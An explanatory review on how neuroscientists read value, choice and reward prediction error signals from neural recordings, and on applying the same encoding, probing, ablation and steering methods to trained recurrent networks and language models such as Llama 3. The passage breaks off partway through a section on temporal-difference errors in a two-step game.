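# Reading value and choice in artificial neural networks with the methods of cognitive neuroscience

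## How neuroscientists read value and choice from neural activity

Neuroscientists who study economic choice record brain activity while an animal or a person chooses between goods. They look for signals that reflect how much the chooser values each option, which option the chooser takes, and how far the outcome differs from what the chooser expected. Single-cell work of this kind began around 2000. Researchers now run the same analyses on artificial neural networks, which also turn inputs into choices. These networks are computer programs made of many simple connected elements that learn a task from examples or rewards. Those studied range from small networks trained on laboratory tasks to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. The vocabulary comes from the animal work, much of it from one experiment with monkeys and fruit juice.

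### A choice between two juices

Neuroscientists measure how much a monkey values a drink by making it trade that drink against another. Value in this sense means the monkey's own preference. *Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value* (Padoa-Schioppa and Cai, 2011) explains the principle with ice cream. If a customer is indifferent between one scoop of chocolate and two scoops of vanilla, the two have equal subjective value to that customer. If we assume that value is proportional to quantity, we can then express the value of any amount of either flavour in scoops of vanilla.

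Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad applied the principle to monkeys in an experiment that they published in 2006. On each trial a monkey chose between two juices in varying amounts, while the researchers recorded single neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the underside of the frontal lobe, just above the eyes. Suppose that a monkey is indifferent between 1 unit of juice A and 2 units of juice B. One unit of A is then worth 2, counted in units of B. Offer the monkey 1A against 3B and the two offer values are 2 and 3. The monkey should take B, so the chosen value is 3 and the choice is B. A few more offers show how these quantities come apart:

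| Offer | Offer value of A | Offer value of B | Chosen value | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1A against 1B | 2 | 1 | 2 | A |
| 1A against 3B | 2 | 3 | 3 | B |
| 2A against 3B | 4 | 3 | 4 | A |
| 1A against 4B | 2 | 4 | 4 | B |

Padoa-Schioppa and Assad found three kinds of cell. An offer value cell's activity varies with the value of one particular juice, whether or not the monkey takes it. A chosen value cell's activity varies with the value of whichever juice the monkey takes. A chosen juice cell responds at one level when the monkey takes A and another when it takes B, regardless of amount. The table shows how to tell them apart. A cell for the offer value of B should respond equally to 1A against 3B and to 2A against 3B, although the monkey chooses differently. A chosen value cell should respond equally to 2A against 3B and to 1A against 4B. These three variables explained the recorded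 population's activity better than the many others the researchers tried, including the total value on offer and the difference between the two values.

The cells' activity did not depend on whether a juice appeared on the left or the right of the screen, or on the direction of the eye movement with which the monkey reported its choice. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai conclude that the values belong to goods, not to places or movements. A cell that encoded the value of apple juice also kept its response when the alternative changed from grape juice to water. Stable values keep choices consistent, because an animal acting on one fixed value for each good cannot take A over B, B over C and C over A. However, when the range of values on offer widens, the same range of firing rates covers the wider range. A given firing rate therefore does not correspond to a fixed value, and researchers have to recalibrate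 it for each context.

Later studies extended the finding to goods that differ in delay, probability or the effort they require. In *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020) found groups of cells in mice that match those in monkeys, except that the mouse cells code the options by their position in space.

Real choices are noisy near the point of indifference, so researchers estimate the exchange rate between juices from a curve. Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022), in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, use a formula that, leaving aside a term for the order of the offers, reads

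P(choose B) = Φ(a₀ + a₁ log(q_B / q_A))

where q_A and q_B are the quantities on offer and Φ is the S-shaped cumulative curve of the normal distribution. The animal is indifferent where the bracket equals zero, which gives a relative value of exp(−a₀/a₁). The coefficient a₁ is the steepness of the curve. Take again an animal for which one A is worth two B. With a steepness of 4 it accepts 3B over 1A on about 95 per cent of trials, and with a steepness of 2 on about 79 per cent. Its tastes are the same in both cases, but its choices are less reliable in the second.

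Ballesta and colleagues showed monkeys two offers one after the other and, on half of the trials, passed a very weak electric current (5 to 15 microamperes) through the orbitofrontal cortex. Current during the first offer had little effect. Current during the second offer made the monkeys' choices less reliable, which flattened the choice curve, but didn't change their tastes, as measured by the relative value. The monkeys could compare the offers only once they had seen both, so Ballesta and colleagues conclude that the region takes part in the comparison. In the same group's earlier work, stronger currents had biased choices in a way that suggested the currents altered the offer values.

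Damage to the orbitofrontal cortex gives further evidence that its activity matters for choice. In a standard test, a researcher feeds an animal one food until it has had enough, then lets it choose between that food and another. Animals without an orbitofrontal cortex switch to the other food much less than healthy animals do. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai cite a study by Camille and colleagues in which patients with damage there made circular choices among foods more often than healthy people of similar background. Researchers are still investigating how the orbitofrontal cortex and its neighbours in the frontal lobe each contribute to choice, according to *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* (Battista, Padoa-Schioppa and Wang, 2026).

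### Learning what an action pays

The juices in these experiments had settled values. In many other tasks the animal has to find out by trial and error what each action pays, and value then means expected reward. The simplest model of this learning keeps one number, Q, for each action and corrects it after each outcome:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

Here r is the reward that the animal has just received and α, the learning rate, is the share of the error r − Q that the correction removes. Only the action taken gets a correction. A second formula, the softmax rule, turns the values into a probability of choice:

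P(choose 1) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(Q₁ − Q₂)))

The difference Q₁ − Q₂ is the decision variable, the internal quantity on which the choice depends. The parameter β sets how strongly this difference influences the choice. At β = 0 the model chooses at random, and at a very high β it almost always takes the action with the higher Q value.

In *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018) simulated a learner with α = 0.1, β = 2.5 and starting values of 0.5. Suppose a learner with these settings, which is at first equally likely to choose either action, takes action 1 and receives a reward of 1. The error is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and Q₁ rises by a tenth of this, to 0.55. The probability of choosing action 1 on the next trial is now about 53 per cent. If the learner takes action 1 again and gets nothing, the error is −0.55 and Q₁ falls to 0.495. If action 1 is instead rewarded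 nine times in ten, Q₁ drifts towards 0.9. When Q₁ is 0.9 and Q₂ is 0.5, the learner takes action 1 on about 73 per cent of trials.

Experimenters cannot observe an animal's Q, so they usually find the α and β that best fit the animal's choices and use them to reconstruct Q₁ and Q₂ for every trial from the record of actions and rewards. They then test whether a neuron's number of spikes (electrical pulses) rises or falls with either value. Studies that used this procedure reported that 10 to 40 per cent of neurons in the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, represent the value of an action, but Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein dispute this interpretation.

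The error term r − Q has a counterpart in the brain. Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, compared a learning algorithm from engineering with recordings from monkeys' midbrain neurons that release dopamine, a chemical messenger. In one task, a monkey had to touch a lever when a light came on to receive a drop of juice. At first, most of the dopamine neurons fired a short burst just after the juice. After several days of training, the burst came at the light instead. When the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, firing dropped below its resting rate when the juice was due, more than a second after the light and with no other event in between.

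A neuron that registered reward would have gone on firing at the juice. One that registered expected reward would have stayed active from the light until the juice came. The observed pattern fits a third quantity, the reward prediction error, which researchers also call the temporal difference or TD error:

δ(t) = r(t) + γV(t+1) − V(t)

V(t) is the total reward that the animal expects from time t onward, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ. If γ is 1 and the juice is worth 1, the animal expects 0 just before an unannounced light and 1 just after it. The error at the light is therefore 0 + 1 − 0 = 1, which corresponds to the burst. When the juice arrives as expected, the error is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, which corresponds to the silence. When the juice doesn't arrive, the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1, which corresponds to the dip.

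In the model, the same error drives learning, because each prediction changes in proportion to δ. This explains why, once a rat has learned that a light predicts food, it learns nothing about a sound that comes on together with the light. The rat already fully expects the food, so the error is zero and the predictions don't change.

### Encoding and decoding

The analyses so far use encoding models, which predict a cell's activity from a variable, such as the offer value of juice B. Decoding models predict the variable from the activity of many cells. The review *Encoding models for developmental cognitive computational neuroscience* makes the same distinction between encoding models, which predict brain activity from features of the stimulus, and decoding models, which do the reverse. According to *Neural Encoding and Decoding at Scale*, decoding measures what information is present in the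 activity, while encoding measures how the activity represents it.

Encoding and decoding analyses can give different answers on the same data, because a decoder can pick up a variable that no single cell shows clearly. For example, one cell might fire at a rate of 10 + v + m and another at 10 − v + m, where v is the value of an offer and m is the animal's level of alertness. If alertness varies much more than value, it will explain most of the variation in an encoding analysis of either cell. A decoder that subtracts the second rate from the first gets exactly 2v, because alertness cancels out.

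The weakness of decoders has the same origin. A decoder will use anything in the activity that correlates with the variable, so its success doesn't show whether the brain ever performs the same subtraction. Researchers use lesions and stimulation to settle that question.

### The counterparts in an artificial network

According to the primer *Artificial neural networks for neuroscientists* (2020), most techniques of systems neuroscience carry over directly to artificial networks. The resemblance that allows this is loose. In *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, Lindsay (2022) describes an artificial neuron as a rough abstraction of a real one that takes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the result through a non-linear function. The weights come from training. Lindsay's argument does not depend on a closer likeness, since the same analysis can be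 applied to two animals that solve a task differently.

In a language model the place to record is the hidden state. The model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer and each token it holds a list of numbers, often several thousand long, and this list is the hidden state. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design in which each layer adds to the list and does not replace it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write one layer as two additions:

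x_mid = x + attention(x)
x_next = x_mid + feedforward(x_mid)

The attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feedforward block processes each token separately. Researchers call the running sum x the residual stream. A recording from layer 20 therefore contains the contributions of all earlier layers.

Here, "unit" can mean either a single coordinate of the hidden state or a neuron inside the feedforward block. Such a neuron computes a weighted sum of the residual stream and, depending on the result, adds a fixed pattern back to it. Either kind of unit may respond to several unrelated things at once, because a network can represent more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction, which is a particular mixture of many units. Some researchers therefore first train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a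 few features drawn from a large set, and then analyze those features as they would analyze cells.

The counterpart of a decoder is the probe, a small model trained to predict some quantity from hidden states. A linear probe uses only a weighted sum, w·h + b, where h is the hidden state, w a list of weights and b a constant. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) traces the method to Alain and Bengio in 2016. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) trained probes to predict a city's latitude and longitude from the hidden state at the city's name, and scored them on cities left out of training. Held-out scoring is essential because a probe with several thousand weights can fit almost anything when it is trained on a few hundred examples. Even a probe that scores well on held-out examples has the same weakness as a decoder. Wu and colleagues warn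 that a language model may not use a variable that a probe can read from its hidden states.

To find out whether the model uses it, researchers intervene. Ablation, the counterpart of a lesion, sets chosen units to zero or removes a direction. *Refit the Probe* (2026) gives the formula for a direction:

h′ = h − (h·ŵ)ŵ

where ŵ is the probe's list of weights, scaled to length one. Steering, the counterpart of electrical stimulation, adds a direction while the model runs, so that h′ = h + cŵ for some strength c. A hidden state with only two numbers is enough to see both at work. Let h = (2, 1) and ŵ = (0.6, 0.8). The probe's reading h·ŵ is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2. Ablation turns h into (0.8, −0.6), for which the reading is 0. Steering with a strength of 1 turns h into (2.6, 1.8), for which the reading is 3. In both cases whatever lies at right angles to ŵ stays as it was. The researcher then looks at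 the model's behaviour. If ŵ carried the value of an option and the model's choices depended on it, steering upward should make the model take that option more often.

A steering direction can be computed without a probe. Wu and colleagues averaged a model's hidden states for sentences about Paris, subtracted the average for neutral sentences, and added the difference to the model's hidden state while it continued an unrelated story. The story shifted towards the Eiffel Tower and stayed fluent.

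*Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability* (2026) directly compares disrupted language models with people who have brain lesions. Using data from 410 people who had lost some of their language after a stroke, the researchers trained models to predict the location of the damage from the kinds of error a patient made. They then disrupted layers of language models, gave the language models the same clinical tests, and used each model's errors to predict the corresponding lesion location in the human brain.

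### What changes when the network is artificial

A neuroscientist records a small sample of cells, for a limited time, with noisy instruments. The essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) describes how researchers studying artificial networks avoid many of these limits. They can record every neuron's response to millions of inputs without noise, return to the same unchanged neurons the next day, and inspect every connection and its strength. Different laboratories can also study the identical network. A neuroscientist who finds an interesting cell soon loses access to it and cannot share it with colleagues, whereas specialists in one well-known image classifier all know a particular unit in it as the car detector.

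Noise can hide neurons that encode value. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein simulated neurons whose firing rates followed the value of one action, and the standard regression identified 42 per cent of them. It missed the rest partly because the reconstructed values differed slightly from the true ones, but mainly because a spike count is only a rough estimate of a firing rate. This second problem does not arise in an artificial network, where each unit's activity can be read exactly. A researcher can also present the network with 1A against 3B, change only the 3 to a 4, and attribute every difference in the hidden states to that change. In a monkey, thirst, attention and the memory of the last trial would also have changed between the two trials.

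Interventions are also easier to control in artificial networks. A strong current applied to the orbitofrontal cortex can spread to nearby fibres and disturb other regions, so Ballesta and colleagues had to argue that theirs was weak enough to stay within it. A researcher who steers a network knows exactly which numbers changed and by how much, can undo the change at once, and can try a thousand variants in an afternoon.

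Artificial networks may pack their features together more densely than brains do, which *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) lists as a possible obstacle to interpretation. Lindsay points out that when researchers cannot make sense of a result in a brain, they often attribute it to input from a region they did not record. An artificial network has no such region, but a researcher who has every weight and activation may still be unable to explain how the network reaches its choice.

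## Value and choice signals in small networks trained on laboratory tasks

The most direct way to apply the monkey analyses to an artificial network is to train the network on the monkey's task. Researchers usually use a recurrent network, in which the units feed their activity back to one another, so that each state depends on the one before. This lets the network hold an offer in memory or build up evidence during a trial, as an animal must. The value-task networks described below have 100 to 500 units each. Each unit is one coordinate of the network's hidden state and stands for a neuron or a small group of neurons. Value in these tasks means expected reward, except where noted.

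### From training to tuning

The network in Battista and colleagues is a typical example. The firing rates r of its units change according to

τ dr/dt = −r + [W_rec r + W_in u + b + noise]₊

where u is the list of inputs, W_in holds the weights from the inputs to the units, W_rec holds the weights between the units, and b is a constant for each unit. The brackets turn negative values into zero. The time constant τ is 100 milliseconds and the simulation advances in steps of 20, so at each step a unit moves a fifth of the way towards the value in the brackets. If that value stays at 1, a unit at 0.5 moves to 0.6 and then to 0.68.

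Training adjusts the weights until the network performs the task well. In supervised training the researcher supplies the correct output for every trial. In reinforcement learning the network tries actions and receives rewards, which is closer to how a laboratory trains an animal. The researcher then freezes the weights, runs thousands of test trials and records every unit. For each unit, each moment and each candidate variable X, the researcher fits a straight line:

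r(t) = β₀ + βX + ε

The fit gives R², the share of the unit's variation that X explains. The unit counts as tuned to the variable with the highest R², if that value exceeds a threshold.

Suppose, for example, that a unit's activity for the four juice offers in the previous section's table is 0.3 for 1A against 1B, 0.4 for 1A against 3B, 0.5 for 2A against 3B and 0.5 for 1A against 4B. The chosen values are 2, 3, 4 and 4, so the line 0.1 + 0.1X fits perfectly and R² is 1. For the choice itself, R² is only 0.09. But R² is 0.81 for the offer value of B, because it is strongly correlated with the chosen value on these four trials. Researchers need many different offers to tell such variables apart.

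The last step is to compare the share of tuned units with the share of tuned neurons in animals. *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices* describes the procedure for 1,526 neurons from two monkeys. The researchers averaged each neuron's spikes over half-second windows for every combination of offers and choice, and kept the neurons whose activity differed significantly between combinations (p < 0.01) in at least one window.

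Battista and colleagues counted a unit as tuned to a variable if the relationship was significant at the 0.05 level and had an R² of at least 0.005, over about 5,000 trials per task. With so many trials, the R² threshold is the stricter condition, yet a unit meets it if the variable explains just 0.5% of its variation, a correlation of 0.07. The share of tuned cells depends on the threshold, the noise and the number of trials, so similar percentages in a network and a monkey are only weak evidence of similar coding.

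### A decision as a path through state space

An influential early comparison of this kind examined evidence and choice but did not measure value. In *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*, Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013) showed two monkeys a cloud of coloured dots, some of which moved in the same direction. Depending on a cue, the monkey had to report either the direction of motion or the prevailing colour by looking at one of two targets. The researchers recorded 388 single neurons and 1,014 small clusters of neurons in and around the frontal eye field, a region of the frontal lobe that helps control eye movements.

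Most single neurons responded to a mixture of motion, colour, context and choice, so Mante and colleagues analysed the population as a whole. The joint activity of N neurons at any moment is a point in an N-dimensional space, and a trial traces a path through this state space. The team used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the points are most spread out, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining spread, and so on. They kept the first 12 components and used regression to find axes for choice, motion, colour and context within them.

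As evidence built up, the path moved along the choice axis towards one of two ends. Motion and colour each pushed it sideways in its own direction, almost as strongly when the monkey had to ignore that feature as when it had to use it. Strong irrelevant motion deflected the path more than moderate relevant motion did, but only the relevant motion had much influence on the choice. The monkeys' brains had therefore not filtered out the irrelevant input before it reached this region.

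Mante and colleagues trained a recurrent network on the same problem to find out how a circuit could ignore an input that it receives at nearly full strength. They used supervised training to make the network output +1 for one choice and −1 for the other. Its activity followed paths through state space that resembled those of the monkeys' neural activity. They then located the states in which the network would stay if its sensory inputs stopped. In each context, these states lay roughly along a line, called a line attractor, with the two choices at its ends. A pulse of input moves the network's state off the line. The state then returns to a point on the line that depends on another direction, the selection vector, which changes with the context.

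In a two-dimensional example, the line attractor runs along the horizontal axis, a pulse of motion moves the state by (1, 1), and a pulse of colour moves it by (1, −1). Both pulses at first move the state 1 unit along the line. The state then returns to the line, moving at right angles to the selection vector. In the motion context this vector is (1, 1), so the state moves from (1, 1) to (2, 0) after a motion pulse, and from (1, −1) back to (0, 0) after a colour pulse. Motion has moved the decision by 2, and colour has had no lasting effect. In the colour context the selection vector is (1, −1) and the results are reversed.

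The network matched the monkeys only partly. In the monkeys the sideways deflections faded before the dots disappeared, whereas in the network they lasted as long as the input, and in one monkey the colour signal fitted the account poorly. Later, Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024), in *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, fitted simple dynamical models directly to the monkeys' prefrontal activity. A model whose internal dynamics changed with the context performed as well as one in which the context slightly altered the inputs, so the recordings are consistent with the trained network's mechanism but do not show that the monkeys' brains used it.

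### Value tuning in networks that learn from reward

In a choice between juices, the better offer depends on the reward each juice brings and cannot be determined from the offers alone, so supervised training does not suit the task. Song, Yang and Wang (2017), in *Reward-based training of recurrent neural networks for cognitive and value-based tasks*, therefore trained networks by reward. For the juice task, they used two recurrent networks of 100 units each. The decision network receives the offers and selects an action. The value network receives the decision network's activity and the selected actions, and predicts the reward still to come.

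Training changes the probability of an action in proportion to the reward prediction error. In one version of the task, juice A was worth 0.22 per unit and juice B 0.1. If the value network predicts 0.3 and the decision network takes four units of B, the error is 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1, and that choice becomes more likely. If the decision network takes one unit of A instead, the error is 0.22 − 0.3 = −0.08, and that choice becomes less likely.

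The trained network was indifferent between one unit of juice A and two of juice B, close to the ratio of 2.2 set by the rewards. When Song and colleagues made A worth 4.1 times as much as B, the network became indifferent between one unit of A and four of B. In the half-second before the decision, about 60 per cent of the value network's active units followed the offer value of one of the juices, 20 per cent followed the chosen value and 20 per cent followed the choice. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad found the same three kinds of cell in the orbitofrontal cortex.

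In a task with moving dots, the value network's output amounted to the chance of success. It rose with the strength of the evidence, whichever direction that evidence favoured. Song and colleagues also trained a network on a version that sometimes offered a sure reward 0.7 times as large as the reward for a correct answer. The network took the sure reward more often when the evidence was weak or brief. When it declined the sure reward, it was more accurate than on trials without that option. Monkeys do the same, and researchers take this as a sign that the animals act on their confidence in each decision.

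The value network affects the decision network only during training, so a trained decision network would make the same choices without it. Yet the value network's units are tuned like cells in the orbitofrontal cortex, so this kind of tuning does not prove that a unit takes part in the choice. Song and colleagues suggest that the orbitofrontal cortex may similarly be needed to learn a task but not to perform it. The stimulation experiment of Ballesta and colleagues is evidence against this as a full explanation, because applying current to that region disrupted monkeys' choices as they were making them.

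Value tuning can arise even in units whose incoming connections are never trained. *A neural network model for the orbitofrontal cortex and task space acquisition* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2018) describes a reservoir network of 500 units, each connected to about a tenth of the others by random, fixed connections. Training changed only the weights from these units to two outputs, one for each choice. The units received the quantities of two juices. Juice A was worth twice as much as juice B, but this preference was used only in the calculation that trained the outputs.

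Zhang and colleagues regressed each unit's activity on the variables that Padoa-Schioppa and Assad had tested in monkeys, which gave ten categories of cell. They found units in nine of these categories, including offer value, chosen value and chosen juice, but in different proportions from the monkeys. The tenth, the ratio of the unchosen to the chosen value, was also rare in the monkeys.

A unit can appear to follow chosen value without any information about the preference. Suppose a unit adds up the quantities in each of the four earlier offers. Its activity is 2, 4, 5 and 5, while the chosen values are 2, 3, 4 and 4. Chosen value gives an R² of 0.97, compared with 0.93 for the total value on offer, so the analysis would label the unit a chosen value unit. *Reservoir Computing Properties of Neural Dynamics in Prefrontal Cortex* (Enel, Procyk and colleagues, 2016) reports that random recurrent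 networks readily produce units that respond to combinations of variables. A researcher who finds value tuning in a trained network therefore has to check how much of it an untrained network would show.

Tuning that arises by chance can still affect behaviour once trained outputs use it. In another task, Zhang and colleagues rewarded only one of two options and switched which one every 100 trials. The network learned each successive switch faster, but only if its units received signals for both the reward and the option chosen. When the researchers silenced 50 units that responded to option A combined with a reward, the network failed to reach the required accuracy in more than half of the blocks tested. Silencing 50 units that responded to option A alone impaired performance much less.

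### Five choice tasks in one network

Battista and colleagues trained networks by reward and built them to resemble the cortex more closely. Each has 256 units, of which 80 per cent are excitatory and 20 per cent inhibitory. An excitatory unit can only raise the activity of the units it connects to, and an inhibitory unit can only lower it, as is broadly true of real neurons. The researchers trained 20 such networks, starting from different random weights, and each learned all five of these tasks:

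| Task | What is on offer | What the network has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Two goods in varying quantities | Compare two values |
| Risky | Two goods, each with a quantity and a probability | Combine quantity with probability |
| Bundles | Two pairs of goods | Add up the values within each pair |
| Ternary | Three goods | Compare three values |
| Sequential | Two goods, one after the other | Keep the first value in memory |

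The value of an offer is ρqp, where q is the quantity, p the probability of receiving it and ρ the worth of one unit of that good. Two units of a good with ρ = 3, offered at a probability of one half, are worth 3. The network receives q and p as inputs but has to learn ρ from its rewards. One output, the actor, selects actions, and another, the critic, predicts future reward. Both read from the same 256 units, whereas Song and colleagues had used separate networks. Training stopped once a network completed at least 99 per cent of test trials and took the best offer on at least 90 per cent of those.

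To describe the networks' tastes, Battista and colleagues fitted a choice curve like the one used for monkeys:

P(choose C) = 1 / (1 + e^(−η ln(V_C / V_E)))

C and E are two of the goods, η is the steepness of the curve, and V is ρqp^γ. The fitted values of ρ closely matched those used in training. The exponent γ measures attitude to risk, with 1 being neutral. It averaged about 1 but ranged from 0.8 to 1.2 across networks. With γ at 1.2, ten units of E at a probability of one half count as 4.4 instead of 5, and with γ at 0.8 they count as 5.7. Training did not target any particular attitude to risk, so these differences probably arose from random starting weights and trial order.

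The share of units tuned to the main variables peaked at about 40 to 50 per cent, which Battista and colleagues describe as consistent with findings in monkeys. Tuning to offer value peaked first, and tuning to chosen value and choice rose later. Part of this order is unavoidable, since a choice that depends on the offers cannot come before them. The early rise of chosen value is also hard to interpret, because in these tasks chosen value correlates with the sum of the offer values, which is available before the offers are compared. Most units stayed tuned to the same variable throughout the trial, but some switched from offer value to choice.

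Under the lenient threshold, most units followed more than one variable. When the researchers kept only cases in which a variable explained at least half of a unit's variation, most units followed just one. But this criterion favours units tuned to a single variable, because a unit that followed two uncorrelated variables equally would pass only if together they explained all of its variation.

The same question is open for animals. In *The Laminar Organization of a Decision Circuit in Orbitofrontal Cortex*, Livi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reanalysed recordings from mice with a method that allows a neuron to carry several variables, and found that about half of the neurons carried two or more. Earlier work from the same group had assigned each neuron to at most one variable. Until neuroscientists agree on whether single neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex carry several variables, researchers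 cannot say that a network matches it on this point.

The population as a whole gave a simpler picture. Battista and colleagues applied principal component analysis to the last 200 milliseconds of the offer period and estimated how many dimensions the activity occupied, using

D = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

where each λ is the variance along one component. Two components with equal variance give D = 2. If one has three times the variance of the other, D is 16/10 = 1.6. The networks used about two dimensions for choices between two options and about three for the ternary task. The first component followed chosen value and the second followed choice. Plotted on these two axes, the trials formed a cluster for each choice, and chosen value increased steadily across each cluster. All 20 networks arrived at this arrangement.

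These two components match the two outputs the networks learned to produce. The critic predicts the coming reward, which at this point is the chosen value, and the actor produces the choice. At least one of them was therefore expected to be prominent in the activity. It is more informative that so little else was, even though each trial of the risky task has two quantities and two probabilities.

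### Where the preferences are and where the comparison happens

Battista and colleagues also examined where a network stores what it has learned about the goods. They trained 50 further networks on the risky task, making good C worth 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 times as much as good E, with ten networks for each ratio. The higher the relative value of C inferred from a network's choices, the stronger the average connection from the input for C's quantity to the units (R² = 0.84). Battista and colleagues conclude that the input weights store the preference. Their evidence is a correlation across networks, in which they varied the rewards and measured the weights. A more direct test would be to change the weights of a trained network and measure how its choices shift.

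The network also has to multiply quantity by probability, but a unit can only add up its weighted inputs. The threshold at zero makes an approximation possible. For example, if quantity q and probability p are both scaled between 0 and 1, a unit that computes [q + p − 1]₊ gives the exact product whenever either input is 0 or 1. When both are 0.5, it gives 0 instead of 0.25, but a population of units with different weights and thresholds can reduce such errors.

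To test whether networks had learned a general rule, Battista and colleagues trained ten of them on a restricted set of offers. Either the probability stayed at 0.5 while the quantity varied, or the quantity stayed at half its maximum while the probability varied. A rule that only adds can value all of these offers correctly. If quantities are counted in units of E and run up to 10, one such rule is 0.5q + 5p − 2.5. This rule fails on new combinations. For example, it values 10 units at a probability of 0.1 at 3, when the true value is 1, and so wrongly ranks that offer above 4 units at 0.5, which is worth 2. The networks chose accurately among 5,000 new combinations, with a slight drop in performance, so they had learned something close to multiplication even though the training set did not require it.

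In their ablation experiment, Battista and colleagues set all the recurrent weights in the trained networks to zero, so the units still received the offers but no longer influenced one another. The networks could no longer choose, but the units' activity still carried the values, and the product of quantity and probability explained that activity better than their sum did. The main components of the activity now followed the sum of the two values and the difference between them. The researchers conclude that the input connections compute the values and the recurrent connections compare them.

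The ablation shows that the network's existing outputs depend on the recurrent connections to produce a choice. A new output trained on the disconnected units might still be able to choose, because the sign of the difference between the two values determines the correct choice. Removing every recurrent connection also changes the general level of activity, so the network's failure to choose does not alone identify the mechanism of comparison.

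The wiring provides more selective evidence. Battista and colleagues grouped the units by type and tuning and averaged the connections between groups. Excitatory units tuned to choosing C drive inhibitory units with the same tuning, which suppress the excitatory units tuned to choosing E, and vice versa. A small advantage for one option therefore grows until that option is chosen. Silencing the inhibitory choice units reduced accuracy at least as much as silencing the excitatory ones. The same inhibition can make a unit's activity fall as a value rises. Silencing all units with such negative tuning to offer value or chosen value reduced accuracy in all five tasks.

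Removing the network's recurrent connections disrupts the comparison of offers but spares the input weights that hold the preferences. This resembles the stimulation experiment of Ballesta and colleagues, in which weak current disrupted monkeys' comparison of offers but not their preferences. The parallel is suggestive, but the current briefly disturbed one region, while the ablation permanently removed every recurrent connection.

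The five tasks share much of the same circuitry within the recurrent network. In one representative network, silencing the units that were active in all tasks impaired all five. Silencing a group that was active mainly in the sequential task impaired that task and left the others largely intact. Networks trained only on the ternary task could perform the standard and risky tasks without further training. Those trained only on the standard task failed at the sequential task because they had never learned to hold a value in memory.

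### What a trained network can show about a brain

A trained network shows that a certain kind of circuit is sufficient for a task. Before these experiments, it was unclear how connections that only add could weigh quantity by probability, or where a circuit might store its exchange rate between two juices. Battista and colleagues now have a working answer to both questions in a network whose parts they can remove one at a time.

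The presence of value and choice signals is much weaker evidence, because the design all but guarantees them. The researchers supply the quantity and probability of every good as separate, clean inputs, define the reward as ρqp, and train the network until it takes the best offer at least nine times in ten. Such a network must carry information about the offers and the choice in some form. The same can't be assumed of a language model, which wasn't trained to choose between juices. The design doesn't settle whether single units or only the population carry a variable, when the variable appears, or which connections produce it. A network can differ from a brain on these points, so agreement on them is more informative.

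Even then, agreement among 20 networks shows only that the solution does not depend on the starting weights. The networks share an architecture, a training algorithm and a set of tasks, and brains may have reached another solution from a different starting point. Song and colleagues also acknowledge that their method of computing weight changes, which traces errors backwards through every moment of a trial, is not biologically plausible. Battista and colleagues use the same method. They also point out that their model has a single population of units, while choice in the brain involves several regions, and they present it as a framework for economic choice, not as a model of the orbitofrontal cortex's anatomy.

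The models are most useful to neuroscience when they make predictions that an animal experiment could contradict. Battista and colleagues predict that silencing the neurons whose firing falls as value rises will make an animal's choices less accurate. They also predict that if training on lopsided rewards makes a network averse to risk, the change will appear in the input weights, upstream of the circuit that compares the offers.

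## Reward prediction errors and expected success in language models

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token of a text. Unlike the training of the small networks in the previous section, this never rewards the model for choosing the better of two options. A language model can still get better at a game while it plays. If the prompt contains the moves and points of earlier rounds, the model often uses them to choose its next move. Researchers call this in-context learning. The weights stay fixed during play, so anything the model learns about the game must be in the hidden states it computes from the prompt.

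In a language model that learns only from its prompt, a reward prediction error would be a quantity that one layer computes and later layers use. It could not change the model's connections, which is what it is thought to do in an animal's brain. The model may not need a prediction error at all. An animal can't replay its past, so it has to correct a running estimate after each outcome. A language model has the whole record in its prompt and could simply average the points that each move has earned. The two methods give identical estimates if the learner corrects its running estimate by 1/n of the error after the nth outcome. Good play therefore doesn't show which method a model uses, and researchers have to look at its hidden states to find out.

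### A two-step game

Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, looked for prediction errors in Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. Llama played 100 games of 30 episodes each. In each episode, it first went left or right, which led to an apple or an orange but earned no points. It then went left or right again and received points. The same moves always had the same results, and the prompt described every earlier episode in plain sentences. Moves in the first seven episodes were random, so that the record covered enough of the options. Llama scored well above chance and often found the best route, while a smaller version with 8 billion weights scored at about chance.

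The researchers fitted a Q-learning model to Llama's moves, as neuroscientists do with animals. Value here means the points that the player can expect. Because the first move pays only indirectly, the prediction error needs an extra term:

δ = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here a is the move made in situation s, s′ is the situation it leads to, and max Q(s′, a′) is the value of the best move available there. The discount factor γ was 0.99. Suppose the learner correctly estimates that the best move at the apple is worth 9 points, but its estimate for going left at the start is still 0. When it goes left and reaches the apple, the error is 0 + 0.99 × 9 − 0 = 8.91. For a myopic learner, which counts only immediate rewards (γ = 0), the error is 0 because the first move never earns a reward, so the first move is where the two kinds of learner differ.

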